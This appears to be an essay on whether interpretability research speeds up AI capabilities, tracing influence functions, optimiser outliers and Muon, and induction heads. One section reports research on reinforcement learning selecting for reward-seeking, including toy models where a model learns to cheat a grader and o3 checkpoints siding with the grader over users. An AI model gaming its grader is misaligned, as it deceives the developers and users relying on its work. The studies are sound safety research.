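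In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to real language models. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or word fragments), then trained them again without any sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or supported a particular fact. If the second model lacked an ability that the first had, the removed sentences had presumably taught that ability. The researchers then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each test item were among those removed.

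K-FAC gave the best results for all four grammatical constructions, and a method that ignores curvature was consistently the weakest. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten came from the removed set. For reflexives such as "himself", the share was at most 30%, while a word-matching search found the right sentences every time. For facts, the share was at most 35%, and a method with a simpler curvature estimate did slightly better than K-FAC.

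The eigenvalue correction made no clear difference in these models, although it had helped in Hong and colleagues' digit networks. Sindlinger and colleagues used compressed gradients and trained each model only once, either of which could hide a small benefit. Still, if greater accuracy does little even for attribution, researchers will have less reason to develop methods that might also be used in optimisers.

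### Whether the gains flow back to optimisers

Estimating the inverse Hessian more accurately and with less compute would in principle help both attribution and training. Hong and colleagues describe considerable recent work in both fields on more accurate curvature estimates. However, the two fields have different requirements for the calculation.

The biggest difference between optimisers and attribution tools is how often they need to estimate curvature. An attribution researcher studies one finished model, so a slow calculation is acceptable if it only has to run once. Grosse and colleagues describe the computation needed to invert K-FAC's matrices as substantial for optimisation but "inconsequential" for influence functions. During training, the curvature changes as the weights change. An optimiser that refreshed its estimate every 100 steps in a run of 100,000 steps would repeat the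 calculation 1,000 times. EK-FAC also needs a lot of memory, storing three extra numbers per weight for a layer with equal numbers of inputs and outputs.

Accuracy also matters differently for attribution and for training. Ignoring interactions between layers makes attribution worse, especially in deep networks. But Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which training that ignored these interactions converged faster and gave better results on new data than training with the full Gauss-Newton matrix. They also point out that K-FAC's approximations help optimisation in ways unrelated to their accuracy. A more accurate Hessian approximation could therefore improve a safety tool but leave an optimiser no better, or even make it worse.

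An attribution result would be most useful to a developer if it reduced the computation needed for each estimate without losing much accuracy. Hong and colleagues mention one candidate, a 2025 method named ASTRA, which uses EK-FAC to speed up an iterative calculation of the inverse. It needs fewer iterations and gives better attribution, but it would still have to run fast enough to be worth repeating throughout training. Neither Hong and colleagues nor Sindlinger and colleagues tried their curvature estimates in an optimiser, so their results show that attribution and optimisation share a calculation but don't demonstrate any spillover into training.

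Any spillover would also be limited. Optimiser designers already had K-FAC, and they have since built other methods that use the structure of weight matrices, such as Shampoo. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, changing the optimiser saved less than half of the computation. An attribution researcher who slightly improved EK-FAC would contribute a small part of that fairly small saving.

### Choosing training data by influence

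Influence scores can improve capability more directly, through the choice of training data. A developer can train on more of the examples that score highly for correct answers, without changing the optimiser or refreshing the Hessian.

Kou and colleagues did this using 100 correct answers as the query and EK-FAC to estimate curvature. They averaged the scores of 17,000 training examples by subject and difficulty, then swapped easy maths problems for hard ones and hard programming tasks for easy ones, keeping the dataset the same size. As a control, they also made the opposite swap. Both swaps brought in new problems from a larger collection, so comparing them helps show how much of any improvement is due to the influence scores.

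| Model and training data | AIME24 | AIME25 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, original data | 10.0 | 6.7 | 77.2 | 33.8 |
| 7 billion weights, recommended swap | 20.0 | 16.7 | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| 7 billion weights, opposite swap | 13.0 | 10.0 | 76.4 | 30.0 |
| 14 billion weights, original data | 20.0 | 13.3 | 84.4 | 45.3 |
| 14 billion weights, recommended swap | 23.0 | 23.3 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
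| 14 billion weights, opposite swap | 20.0 | 23.3 | 83.0 | 43.8 |

The recommended swap did at least as well as the opposite one on every test, which supports the influence scores. But the opposite swap also beat the original data on both AIME tests for the smaller model, and it matched the recommended swap on AIME25 for the larger one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the new problems, or from chance, because the AIME tests are short. The larger model gained only 0.2 points on programming.

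A second experiment gives separate evidence. Some worked solutions in the training data include a search for another approach after the right answer. The influence scores suggested that these passages were helpful, although other researchers had considered them wasted effort. When Kou and colleagues cut them from the training data, the 7-billion-weight model's score fell from 77.2 to 73.8 on MATH500 and from 33.8 to 32.0 on LiveCodeBench.

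Attribution can also target a part of a model instead of its answers. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) replaced the usual query with a measure of how well a single attention head does a known job, and calculated influence using only that head's weights. The study mostly examined induction heads, in four models with 14 million to 160 million weights. Duplicating the most influential training samples, at most 10% of the total, made the heads form sooner, and removing those samples made the heads form later. The same changes to random samples had no such effect.

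Many of the influential samples were repetitive text such as XML and LaTeX code, and some looked meaningless. The researchers had a language model describe the patterns in the smallest model's top 2,000 samples and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this text raised the induction heads' scores by 10 to 16% across the four models. The 160-million-weight model gained 9.8% from patterns in the smallest model's samples but only 2.6% from patterns in its own, so a developer could run the compute-heavy analysis on a small model and use the results on a larger one.

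This is close to the kind of spillover that critics of interpretability worry about. The researchers used attribution and knowledge of what a component does to make it develop faster. The models' ability to use earlier parts of a text also rose and fell with the strength of their induction heads. However, the advantage was mostly in timing, since the models ended up with similar head scores whether data had been duplicated, removed or left unaltered. Tests of general language modelling and factual knowledge showed almost no difference. Chen and colleagues present this as evidence that their method does no harm, but it also means they did not produce a generally more capable model.

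All three researchers later took part in a study that casts doubt on the simplest use of influence scores. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether models admit that they cannot answer a question. For four open models with 1 billion to 7 billion weights, they selected the 2.5% of training examples that appeared to help or harm this behaviour most. Deleting these examples or counting them twice had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Keeping the questions but rewriting the answers worked much better, and worked better on the selected examples than on random ones.

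An influence score can find a useful place to intervene even when it predicts the effect of an intervention badly. This limits what automatic filtering can achieve for a developer who wants capability. Rewriting could still help, but the developer would need better answers, which are expensive to produce for hard maths or programming problems. An alignment researcher who wants a model to say "I don't know" can write the new answers from a template. The method may favour safety in this way, although Luo and colleagues did not test it on mathematics or code.

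### Theories of what training produces

Some alignment researchers study training itself, hoping to predict when a model will acquire a dangerous goal or habit. Their theories are about optimisation in a broad sense, especially the reward and the variety of training tasks.

Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics for models whose Hessian has no inverse, as is common in neural networks. Its local learning coefficient, λ, measures how complex a solution is. As ε shrinks, the volume of the region around a solution where the loss is within ε of its lowest value shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. For the loss ½(100a² + b²), this region is an ellipse with area 0.2πε, so λ is 1. If b had no effect on the loss, the region would be a strip whose width is proportional to the square root of ε, and λ would be ½. A lower λ means that more combinations of weights have nearly the lowest loss,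 so the solution is simpler. The curvature of 100 changes the size of the ellipse but not the exponent, so λ measures something different from what an optimiser gets from H⁻¹.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) applies this to an agent that learns to reach a piece of cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of training episodes and at a random location in the rest. At first the agent moved up or left with equal probability. Later it reliably headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. It went straight to the cheese only in the last phase. Regret, the difference between the reward from the best possible behaviour and the reward the agent got, fell in steps, while the estimated coefficient rose in steps.

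The middle phase is interesting for safety because the agent often got the cheese while really heading for a corner. Researchers might use a sudden change in complexity to detect that a model had started to follow a different rule. A developer might also use it to predict that a training run was about to improve. Unlike H⁻¹, though, the coefficient does not provide a rule for updating the weights, so the developer would still have to work out how to respond.

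Other theories treat reinforcement learning as a kind of selection. Geodesic, an alignment research group, studied a model that chooses between actions and becomes more likely to repeat those with above-average rewards. Suppose two actions earn a reward of 1 and have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and a third earns nothing. Both rewarded actions beat the average by 0.7, but the model tries the first twice as often and so reinforces it twice as much. After one update with a learning rate of 1, their probabilities are about 0.25 and 0.12, and the ratio has risen from 2 to about 2.15. The ratio keeps rising with further updates, even though both actions earn the same reward. If one action stands for doing a task honestly and the other for doing it only to please a grader, the model's tendencies before reinforcement learning can determine which motive becomes dominant.

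Geodesic also considered a case where honest work succeeds 80% of the time and cheating always succeeds. A model that rarely cheated at the start first learned to do honest work, but enough further training still led it to cheat. The researchers stress that none of this proves that language models behave the same way.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation sets the change in a trait's average level equal to the covariance between the trait and reward, divided by the average reward. If half of a model's answers have a trait and receive an average reward of 0.6, while the others receive 0.4, the covariance is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5. The share of answers with the trait therefore rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%. In a simulation where reward depended only on the quality of an action, a trait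 spread if it tended to accompany high quality and declined if it tended to accompany poor quality. The equation closely matched both changes. A trait that no action displayed could not spread.

The online essay *Physics of RL* examines when such selection should favour reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded and acts on that. In its simplified model, each task can be solved either by reward-seeking or by a skill specific to the task, and whichever approach the model uses more often improves faster. Lessons can also transfer between tasks. If there are 100 tasks and a lesson on one counts for 5% of a lesson on each of the others, an approach that transfers in this way gets almost six times as much practice on each task as one that doesn't. The essay predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, provided it starts with an advantage and transfers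 at least as well as the specific skills. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety it needs to overtake them.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined four stages of a reinforcement learning run, without safety training, for OpenAI's o3 model. The researchers taught the version from each stage that its grader favoured one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning selects for reward-seeking, but a single run cannot test the prediction about variety.

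These equations apply to useful traits as well. *Physics of RL* notes that the same analysis could describe any pattern of thought that helps on enough tasks, and a commenter pointed out that the abstract reasoning skills developers want are general in this way. A developer who wanted a model to check its work more carefully could use the Price equation to see whether the reward favoured that habit. If the theories are accurate, they are therefore unlikely to be useful only for alignment. They could still help alignment more than capabilities, because developers already know that varied training tends to produce general skills, whereas the warning that it may also produce reward-seeking is newer.

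### Reinforcement learning updates that are nearly rank one

A finding about the shape of weight updates has already led to a faster training method. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) set out to explain how reinforcement learning improves reasoning and to make the training more efficient in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*. They subtracted each model's weights before reinforcement learning from its weights afterwards and broke the resulting matrices into simpler parts.

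The simplest part is a rank-one matrix, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. A 4,000-by-4,000 matrix has 16 million entries, but 8,000 numbers can describe it if its rank is one. Cai and colleagues kept only the largest rank-one part of each update, scaled it up to the size of the whole update, and added it to the original model. Across 13 models with 7 billion to 32 billion weights, this recovered an average of 99% of the trained models' reasoning performance. Models trained to imitate written answers did not show the same pattern.

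The rank-one part also changed almost linearly during training. The researchers used this to build AlphaRL, which saves the weights at several points early in a run. It then fits a line between the rank-one updates and the model's score on a maths test, and extends the line to the score expected at the end. Stopping after 40% of the training steps gives the reported speed-up of up to 2.5 times. The table shows average scores on six reasoning tests for a model with 8 billion weights and three reinforcement learning algorithms.

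| Algorithm | Full training | 40% of training | 40% with AlphaRL | Share of the remaining gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 53.4 | 46.3 | 53.3 | 99% |
| GRPO | 51.5 | 45.3 | 49.4 | 66% |
| RLOO | 50.8 | 46.4 | 48.5 | 47% |

Cai and colleagues emphasise that AlphaRL keeps about 96% or more of the final performance. This measure is generous, because the RLOO model already had 91% of its final performance when the researchers stopped training. AlphaRL provided nearly all of the remaining gain for DAPO but only about half for RLOO. A speed-up of 2.5 times with no real loss therefore holds for one of the three algorithms. It also applies only to reinforcement learning, not to the pretraining before it.

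Even so, this is stronger evidence of spillover than the shared Hessian, because the researchers went from studying a model's weights to a faster way of training it within a single paper. It is less clear how much of this counts as spillover from alignment, since they wanted faster training from the start. Cai and colleagues also suggest using the same regularity to monitor training, which might help with safety. If harmful traits followed equally straight lines, researchers could detect them early and stop a run before the traits developed fully. However, Cai and colleagues predicted only reasoning scores in their AlphaRL experiments.

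## How a finding about the Adam optimiser reached training recipes

The clearest case of interpretability research influencing the choice of optimiser began in March 2023, when three researchers at Anthropic tried to explain why a few of the numbers inside language models grow much larger than the rest and came to suspect Adam. In June 2025, researchers in South Korea cited this suspicion when they presented a training recipe that replaces Adam with Muon for most of a model's weights. Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run, and models trained with this recipe lose much less accuracy when compressed. This case is evidence about optimisation in the narrow sense, although the recipe also changes the architecture.

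### Why Adam depends on the choice of axes

For every weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − ηm/(√v + ε)

The constants β₁ and β₂ determine how far back the averages reach, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero. Dividing by √v makes the steps for all the weights similar in size, even if one weight's gradients are usually a thousand times larger than another's.

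If the averages contain only the current gradient and ε is negligible, m/√v is 1 for any positive gradient and −1 for any negative one. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) uses this sign rule as a simple stand-in for Adam.

The sign rule gives different results in different coordinates. For a gradient of (3, 4), it moves the weights against the direction (1, 1). If the axes are rotated so that the first one points along the gradient, the gradient becomes (5, 0), and the rule moves the weights against (1, 0). In the original axes, that direction is (0.6, 0.8) rather than (1, 1). Plain gradient descent moves the weights against (5, 0) in the rotated axes, which is (3, 4) in the original ones, so the rotation doesn't change its step.

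### Anthropic's outlier experiments

Each layer of a transformer reads from a shared list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its results to it. The layers do this through weight matrices, so someone could rotate the stream, adjust the matrices to match, and get a model with the same outputs. In theory, no coordinate of the stream should therefore have a special role. If some coordinates do, researchers say the stream has a privileged basis (a basis is a choice of axes).

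Tim Dettmers, who studied how to run large models in less memory, had found that real models do not behave this way. In large transformers, some coordinates held values up to 20 times larger than those in any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) followed up on these outliers in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They found 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280 in a typical layer of an Anthropic model with 200 million weights.

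They measured the effect with kurtosis, which for values that average zero is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average square. A few very large values can raise it a lot. Values that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3, and the coordinates of a long vector pointing in a random direction have roughly the same. If one of 1,000 such values were 20 times the typical size, the kurtosis would be about 83. The stream in Anthropic's model had a kurtosis far above 3, but a random rotation brought it down to almost exactly 3, so the large values must have been lined up with the axes.

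Elhage and colleagues then looked for what singled out those axes. Layer normalisation, which rescales the stream, treats some coordinates slightly differently from others. When they replaced it with a version that treats all coordinates alike, the outliers still appeared.

Rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic were another possible cause of the large values. To test this, the researchers trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers' own calculations. The model learned just as well, but the large values appeared only in the coordinates that the layers used for calculation. In another model, every read from the stream and every write to it used a different rotation, and the large values almost disappeared.

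Transformers therefore did not need special coordinates to work well. Adam was the strongest remaining operation that depended on the axes, so Elhage and colleagues provisionally identified it as the cause. They had not ruled out other mechanisms, and they left the most direct test, training with a different optimiser, to others.

Two researchers outside Anthropic ran that test in 2024 and named the Anthropic work as their main motivation. They trained the same 12-million-weight model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum (a running average of past gradients). Both versions reached the same loss, but excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent.

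This is strong evidence that Adam caused the outliers in that model, though the model was tiny. It also reassured interpretability researchers that their mathematical account of transformers was incomplete rather than wrong, because it left out training. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps as Adam, so it was not a practical alternative for developers.

### Outliers, quantisation and Shampoo

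Outliers matter to developers because of quantisation, which is storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. A simple 4-bit scheme divides each row of numbers by a scale and rounds to whole numbers from −7 to 7. If the largest number in the row is 1.4, the available levels are 0.2 apart. If the row also contains an outlier of 28, the levels are 4 apart and every number between −2 and 2 rounds to zero.

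In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) wanted to prevent this damage during training. An outlier feature is a coordinate whose values are much larger than average for its layer. They credited Elhage and colleagues with a similar test of normalisation layers, an earlier variant of the kurtosis measure they used, and a similar result from random rotations. They also built on several quantisation papers unrelated to interpretability.

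Their main addition was to try optimisers that compute their own axes. Shampoo, introduced in 2018, keeps statistics on the rows and columns of each gradient matrix. It uses these to find axes that suit the gradients, rescales the gradient along them, and rotates the result back. SOAP, from 2024, applies AdamW's scaling in Shampoo's axes. Both belong to the same broad family as K-FAC. They still rescale coordinates one at a time, but in the computed axes rather than those in which the network stores its weights.

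He and colleagues trained models with 125 million weights, then rounded the weights and activations to 8 bits. They also designed an "Outlier Protected" architecture without the usual normalisation layers. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) at the same peak learning rate. The minimum value for this version of kurtosis is 1.

| Architecture | Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity before rounding | Perplexity at 8 bits |
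|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | AdamW | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Standard | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Outlier Protected | AdamW | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| Outlier Protected | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

Changing the optimiser removed most of the damage from rounding, but changing the architecture alone removed slightly more. He et al. concluded that the most extreme outliers come from combining standard normalisation layers with per-coordinate scaling. A developer could therefore avoid most of the problem by changing the architecture, without knowing about Adam's role in it.

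Kurtosis was also an imperfect predictor of 8-bit performance. Raising Adam's ε in the standard model lowered kurtosis from 61.4 to 43.6, yet 8-bit perplexity rose from 59 to 216. That figure varied a lot between repetitions of the rounding, but the result is hardly evidence that fewer outliers always help.

### Muon and Outlier-Safe Pre-Training

Shampoo's statistics take up time and memory. Muon also avoids per-coordinate scaling but needs much less of both. It treats the running average of the gradients for a block of weights as a matrix M and factors it:

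M = UΣVᵀ

The matrices U and V contain directions, and the diagonal matrix Σ contains the strength of the gradient along each pair of directions. Muon discards the strengths and updates the weights W with what remains:

W ← W − ηUVᵀ

If the strengths are 10 and 0.1, both directions get steps of the same size. Rotating the axes rotates U or V in the same way, so rotating back recovers the original step. For instance, if M has the single column (3, 4), then U is (0.6, 0.8) and Σ is 5. Muon moves the weights in the direction opposite to (0.6, 0.8), whichever axes the calculation uses. In practice, Muon approximates UVᵀ with a short series of matrix multiplications, because computing the exact factors is slow.

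Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, built their recipe around the Muon optimiser. They took the concept of a privileged basis from Elhage and colleagues. They cited Elhage and colleagues, the 2024 test with gradient descent, He and colleagues, and one other paper for the claim that optimisers such as Adam may be the main cause of outliers. They preferred Muon to Shampoo because, on their hardware, Muon trained at 97.9% of Adam's speed, while Shampoo trained at 75.5% and needed about three times Adam's memory.

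The recipe makes two other changes. It gives each normalisation layer one adjustable scale for all coordinates instead of one for each. It also adds extra matrices beside the embeddings, which convert between tokens and lists of numbers. Adam still trains the embeddings, because using Muon there would slow training by a further 6%, and the extra matrices spread any resulting outliers over many coordinates. Developers can merge these matrices into the embeddings after training, so they don't slow the finished model.

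Park and colleagues trained two models with 1.4 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens each, one with the Outlier-Safe recipe and one with Adam. After simple rounding to 4 bits, the Outlier-Safe model averaged 35.7 on ten tests, while the Adam model averaged 26.5 and scored close to chance on several of them. The Outlier-Safe recipe added 2% to training time.

Shorter training runs of 100 billion tokens help show where the improvement came from. The last column shows results with a fixed rotation added inside some layers when the model runs, which spreads out large values before rounding.

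| Training | Excess kurtosis | Score before rounding | Score at 4 bits | Score at 4 bits with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 | 41.5 | 26.5 | 27.2 |
| Muon alone | 1,575 | 41.5 | 29.4 | 38.6 |
| Full recipe | 0.04 | 41.4 | 37.9 | 39.1 |

Muon alone left most of the outliers in place and gave about a quarter of the full recipe's improvement at 4 bits, but Muon with the extra rotation gave nearly all of it. How much of the improvement comes from the optimiser therefore depends on how a developer compresses the model. These runs also did not include Adam with both architectural changes, so they don't measure how much those changes would achieve without Muon.

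The comparison using simple rounding overstates the recipe's value to a developer who already uses a good compression method. After simple rounding, the Adam model's perplexity was over 14,000 and the Outlier-Safe model's was 46. With SpinQuant, which learns rotations that make a finished model easier to compress, the perplexities were 14.9 and 13.7, so the recipe kept only a much smaller advantage.

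The recipe's benefit is cheaper deployment. It did not make the model more capable in the ordinary sense, since scores before rounding were almost the same in the shorter runs. Rounding 1.4 billion weights from 16 bits each to 4 shrinks them from 2.8 gigabytes to 0.7. Lower running costs could still help training indirectly, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate many answers.

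### Whether fewer outliers lead to better compression

Later work casts doubt on the link between outliers and compression. *Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with six optimisers at the same loss, so that they were about equally good before rounding. Muon consistently produced the lowest ratio of the largest activation to the median one, and Shampoo produced the highest. If outliers were the main problem, Muon's models should have degraded least when rounded, but they did not.

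At 1.5 billion weights, the average score after 4-bit rounding was 63.9 for Shampoo, 62.5 for AdamW and 47.8 for Muon. Vlassis and colleagues explain that outlier ratios did not predict these results because each ratio describes the error in one layer, whereas the damage to a model depends on how errors build up and spread through all its layers. Muon also did worse as models grew, going from slightly ahead of AdamW at 125 million weights to almost 15 points behind at 1.5 billion.

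Vlassis and colleagues used Muon without the other two changes in Park and colleagues' recipe, so this result doesn't contradict the full recipe. It does show that replacing Adam with Muon is not enough to make a model easy to compress. The Adam models' scores fell almost to chance in Park and colleagues' tests, while Vlassis and colleagues' AdamW models kept most of their accuracy. Vlassis and colleagues used a different architecture, with extra normalisation inside the attention layers, and trained on at most 30 billion tokens. Either difference might explain why Adam did less harm in their study.

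Research in 2026 has not restored the simple account. *Bit-by-Bit* (2026) rounds the model's numbers throughout training so that the model can adapt to the rounding errors. Muon had no consistent advantage over AdamW in this setting and was sometimes slightly worse. Sander, Jalaian and Dasari (2026) reported in *Advancing Model Refinement* that fine-tuning with Muon made models easier to compress to 4 bits. They later discovered that their software had silently used AdamW in both halves of the comparison, and they now warn readers not to rely on the result.

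In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied outliers in models pretrained with 4-bit arithmetic. Pretraining in 4-bit would be a more direct capability gain, since it speeds up training as well as making the finished model cheaper to run. They traced the outliers to parts of the architecture, including the softmax function that sets attention weights and the gates that control how much information passes through a layer. Outliers moved around early in training but later settled in a few fixed channels, so the researchers left the optimiser unchanged and corrected the rounding errors in those channels. This correction, along with extra precision for some sensitive operations, reduced the loss penalty for 4-bit training from 0.94% to 0.58% in a model with 1.3 billion weights.

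### What the interpretability work added

Muon has spread widely, but mainly for reasons unrelated to outliers. Its designers developed it in 2024 from a mathematical analysis of Shampoo, an earlier optimiser, and that October it set a record in a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Jordan's code repository for the method, *Muon optimizer*, claims over 30% better sample efficiency (a model learns more from the same amount of data) with less than 3% more running time.

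The Chinese company Moonshot AI then adapted Muon to larger models by adding weight decay, which gradually shrinks the weights, and by matching the size of its updates to AdamW's. According to *MuonAll* (2025), the first model trained this way was Moonlight, which has 16 billion weights, uses 3 billion at a time, and was trained on 5.7 trillion tokens. *MeqMuon* (2026) lists two large open-weight models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4, as later models trained with the same changes. Qu and colleagues add GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.7, and report that Muon is roughly twice as compute-efficient as Adam and uses less memory. PyTorch, a standard software library for training neural networks, now includes both Jordan's version and Moonshot's.

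A factor of two is at the high end of the estimates. Xu's *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) concludes that methods such as Muon are a real advance but that no optimiser beats AdamW in every setting, because rankings change with model size, batch size and the amount of data. For example, *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Muon-trained language models also did better after fine-tuning. But *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that, with enough pretraining data, 60-million-weight models did better after fine-tuning if they were pretrained with AdamW, even though Muon still had the lower pretraining loss.

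Researchers also disagree about why Muon works. In *Muon is Not That Special*, Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) report that replacing Σ with random or inverted strengths works just as well as replacing it with equal ones. Developers adopted Muon without settling this question, much as they adopted Adam before anyone connected it with outliers.

Interpretability therefore had little to do with either the invention of Muon or its adoption by large developers. Quantisation researchers, not interpretability researchers, discovered the outliers, and by 2023 they had also designed a gated form of attention that reduced them. He and colleagues used it as one of their points of comparison.

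Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic explained why the outliers were strange and pointed to the optimiser as a cause. Other explanations, some of them earlier, focused on normalisation or attention. Park and colleagues cite four papers that attribute the outliers to the optimiser, and Elhage and colleagues' is the earliest by about a year. The finding fails the test of separation in content, because people who wanted cheaper models cited and used it.

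The finding probably added little capability. Compression was valuable enough that other researchers had good reason to keep looking for the cause of outliers, and He and colleagues might have tried Shampoo and SOAP anyway because these optimisers were already known to learn faster per step. A developer who switched to Muon for speed would also have got whatever compression benefit it brings without reading any interpretability research. Such a developer would have missed only the Outlier-Safe recipe's changes to the normalisation layers and the embeddings, both of which drew heavily on earlier quantisation work.

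## How findings about attention heads reached new model architectures

Interpretability research has influenced architecture more directly than it has influenced the optimiser. In March 2022, researchers at Anthropic published a study of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue patterns from earlier in the text. Nine months later, researchers at Stanford University and the University at Buffalo used a test based on induction heads to design H3, a layer that performs some of the functions of attention with less computation. Several large models now combine attention with related layers, although most of the ideas behind those layers come from other research.

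### What induction heads do

An attention head lets a model draw on earlier tokens when it processes the current one. For each token, the head computes a query q, a key k and a value v, each of them a list of numbers. The score for token i, q·k_i, is the sum of the products of matching entries in the current query and that token's key. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

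weight of token i = exp(q·k_i) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j)

The sum runs over all tokens up to the current one, and the head's output is the average of their values, weighted by these weights. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 give weights of about 79%, 11% and 11%. The head compares every query with every earlier key, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. The model also has to keep all the earlier keys and values in memory.

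An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer. Suppose a text contains A B C D A. A "previous-token head" copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of B records that A came before it. At the second A, the induction head's query matches keys that record a preceding A. The head therefore attends mostly to B and makes B more likely as the next token. This works for any A and B, including random strings that never appeared in training.

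Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, a model's ability to make better predictions when it has more preceding text. They measured this by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. In the 34 Transformers they studied, most of the ability appeared abruptly, early in training, just as induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the increase in in-context learning shifted to match. Switching off individual heads gave strong causal evidence in small models that contained only attention layers. For large models the evidence was mainly correlational, and Olsson and colleagues described their case as circumstantial.

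Their stated motive was safety. They hoped reverse-engineering models would help researchers anticipate problems, and they noted that dangerous behaviour might also emerge abruptly during training. Later, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that in a simplified Transformer, the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the context length. If that held for large models, developers might save computation by starting training with short texts, but this would need testing.

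### H3 and the recall test

State space models are an older way to process sequences, with roots in control theory. They replace the growing store of keys and values with a state x of fixed size:

x_i = Ax_{i−1} + Bu_i

y_i = Cx_i

Here u_i is the current input, y_i is the output, and A, B and C are matrices that stay the same for every token. Such models need less computation than attention on long texts, but in 2022 they were clearly worse at language.

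Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two small tasks to find out why. In the induction task, a special token appears once in the middle of a sequence and again at the end, and the model must produce the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then a key, such as "a", and must produce the value paired with it, in this case 2. Random guessing scores 5% on induction and 25% on recall. The table shows the results for two-layer models, along with the perplexity on ordinary web text of larger models with about 125 million weights.

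| Layer type | Induction (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention | 100 | 100 | 20.6 | – |

Fu and colleagues concluded that existing state space models could not reliably remember what came after a particular token or compare tokens with one another. They designed H3 to do both:

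output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, and Q, K and V play roughly the roles of attention's queries, keys and values. In the recall example, the "shift" model holds the previous token. When the layer reaches 2, the previous token is "a", so the inner multiplication passes the 2 to the "diagonal" model, which keeps it for the rest of the text. When "a" appears again, multiplying by Q outputs the 2.

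The test guided H3's design, and H3 cut most of the gap to attention on real text. But better test results did not always mean better language modelling. S4D beat Gated State Spaces on both tasks but had a higher perplexity. H3's perplexity advantage over Gated State Spaces shrank from 3 points to 0.2 once each model had two attention layers. Most of the hybrid's success therefore came from adding some attention, which had already been tried with Gated State Spaces.

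The largest H3 hybrid had 2.7 billion weights and a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large public collection of text. GPT-Neo, a Transformer of the same size, had a perplexity of 5.7. A hybrid with 1.3 billion weights generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a Transformer. Training at this scale also depended on a faster algorithm for Fourier transforms, which was unrelated to induction heads.

Fu and colleagues wrote that mechanistic studies of Transformers had informed both H3's design and their choice of tasks. Poli and colleagues, who built on H3 to design the Hyena architecture in 2023, wrote that their work "would not have been possible without" research that included Olsson and colleagues' paper. These acknowledgements are good evidence for one of the three routes that Hobbhahn and Chan described, in which a finding gives other researchers an idea for a better model.

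### What the test missed

A year after H3, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Zoology* that the small recall task, which H3 had solved almost perfectly, was too easy a test. They trained 17 language models with different architectures and looked for tokens that completed a rare pair already seen in the same text, such as the surname in a second mention of "Tim Rice". These made up 6.4% of tokens but accounted for 82% of the average gap between attention and architectures that use less compute. H3's perplexity on these tokens was 6.75, compared with 2.16 for attention, while the two were nearly equal on all other tokens.

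The original task had a small vocabulary and only one query, always at the end. Real text requires several recalls at unpredictable distances, so Arora and colleagues wrote a harder version called multi-query associative recall. After "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2", a model must give the numbers paired with A, C, F, E and B in turn. Two-layer attention models that represented each token with 64 numbers solved the task at every sequence length tested. H3, Hyena and similar models needed at least as many numbers per token as there were tokens in the sequence.

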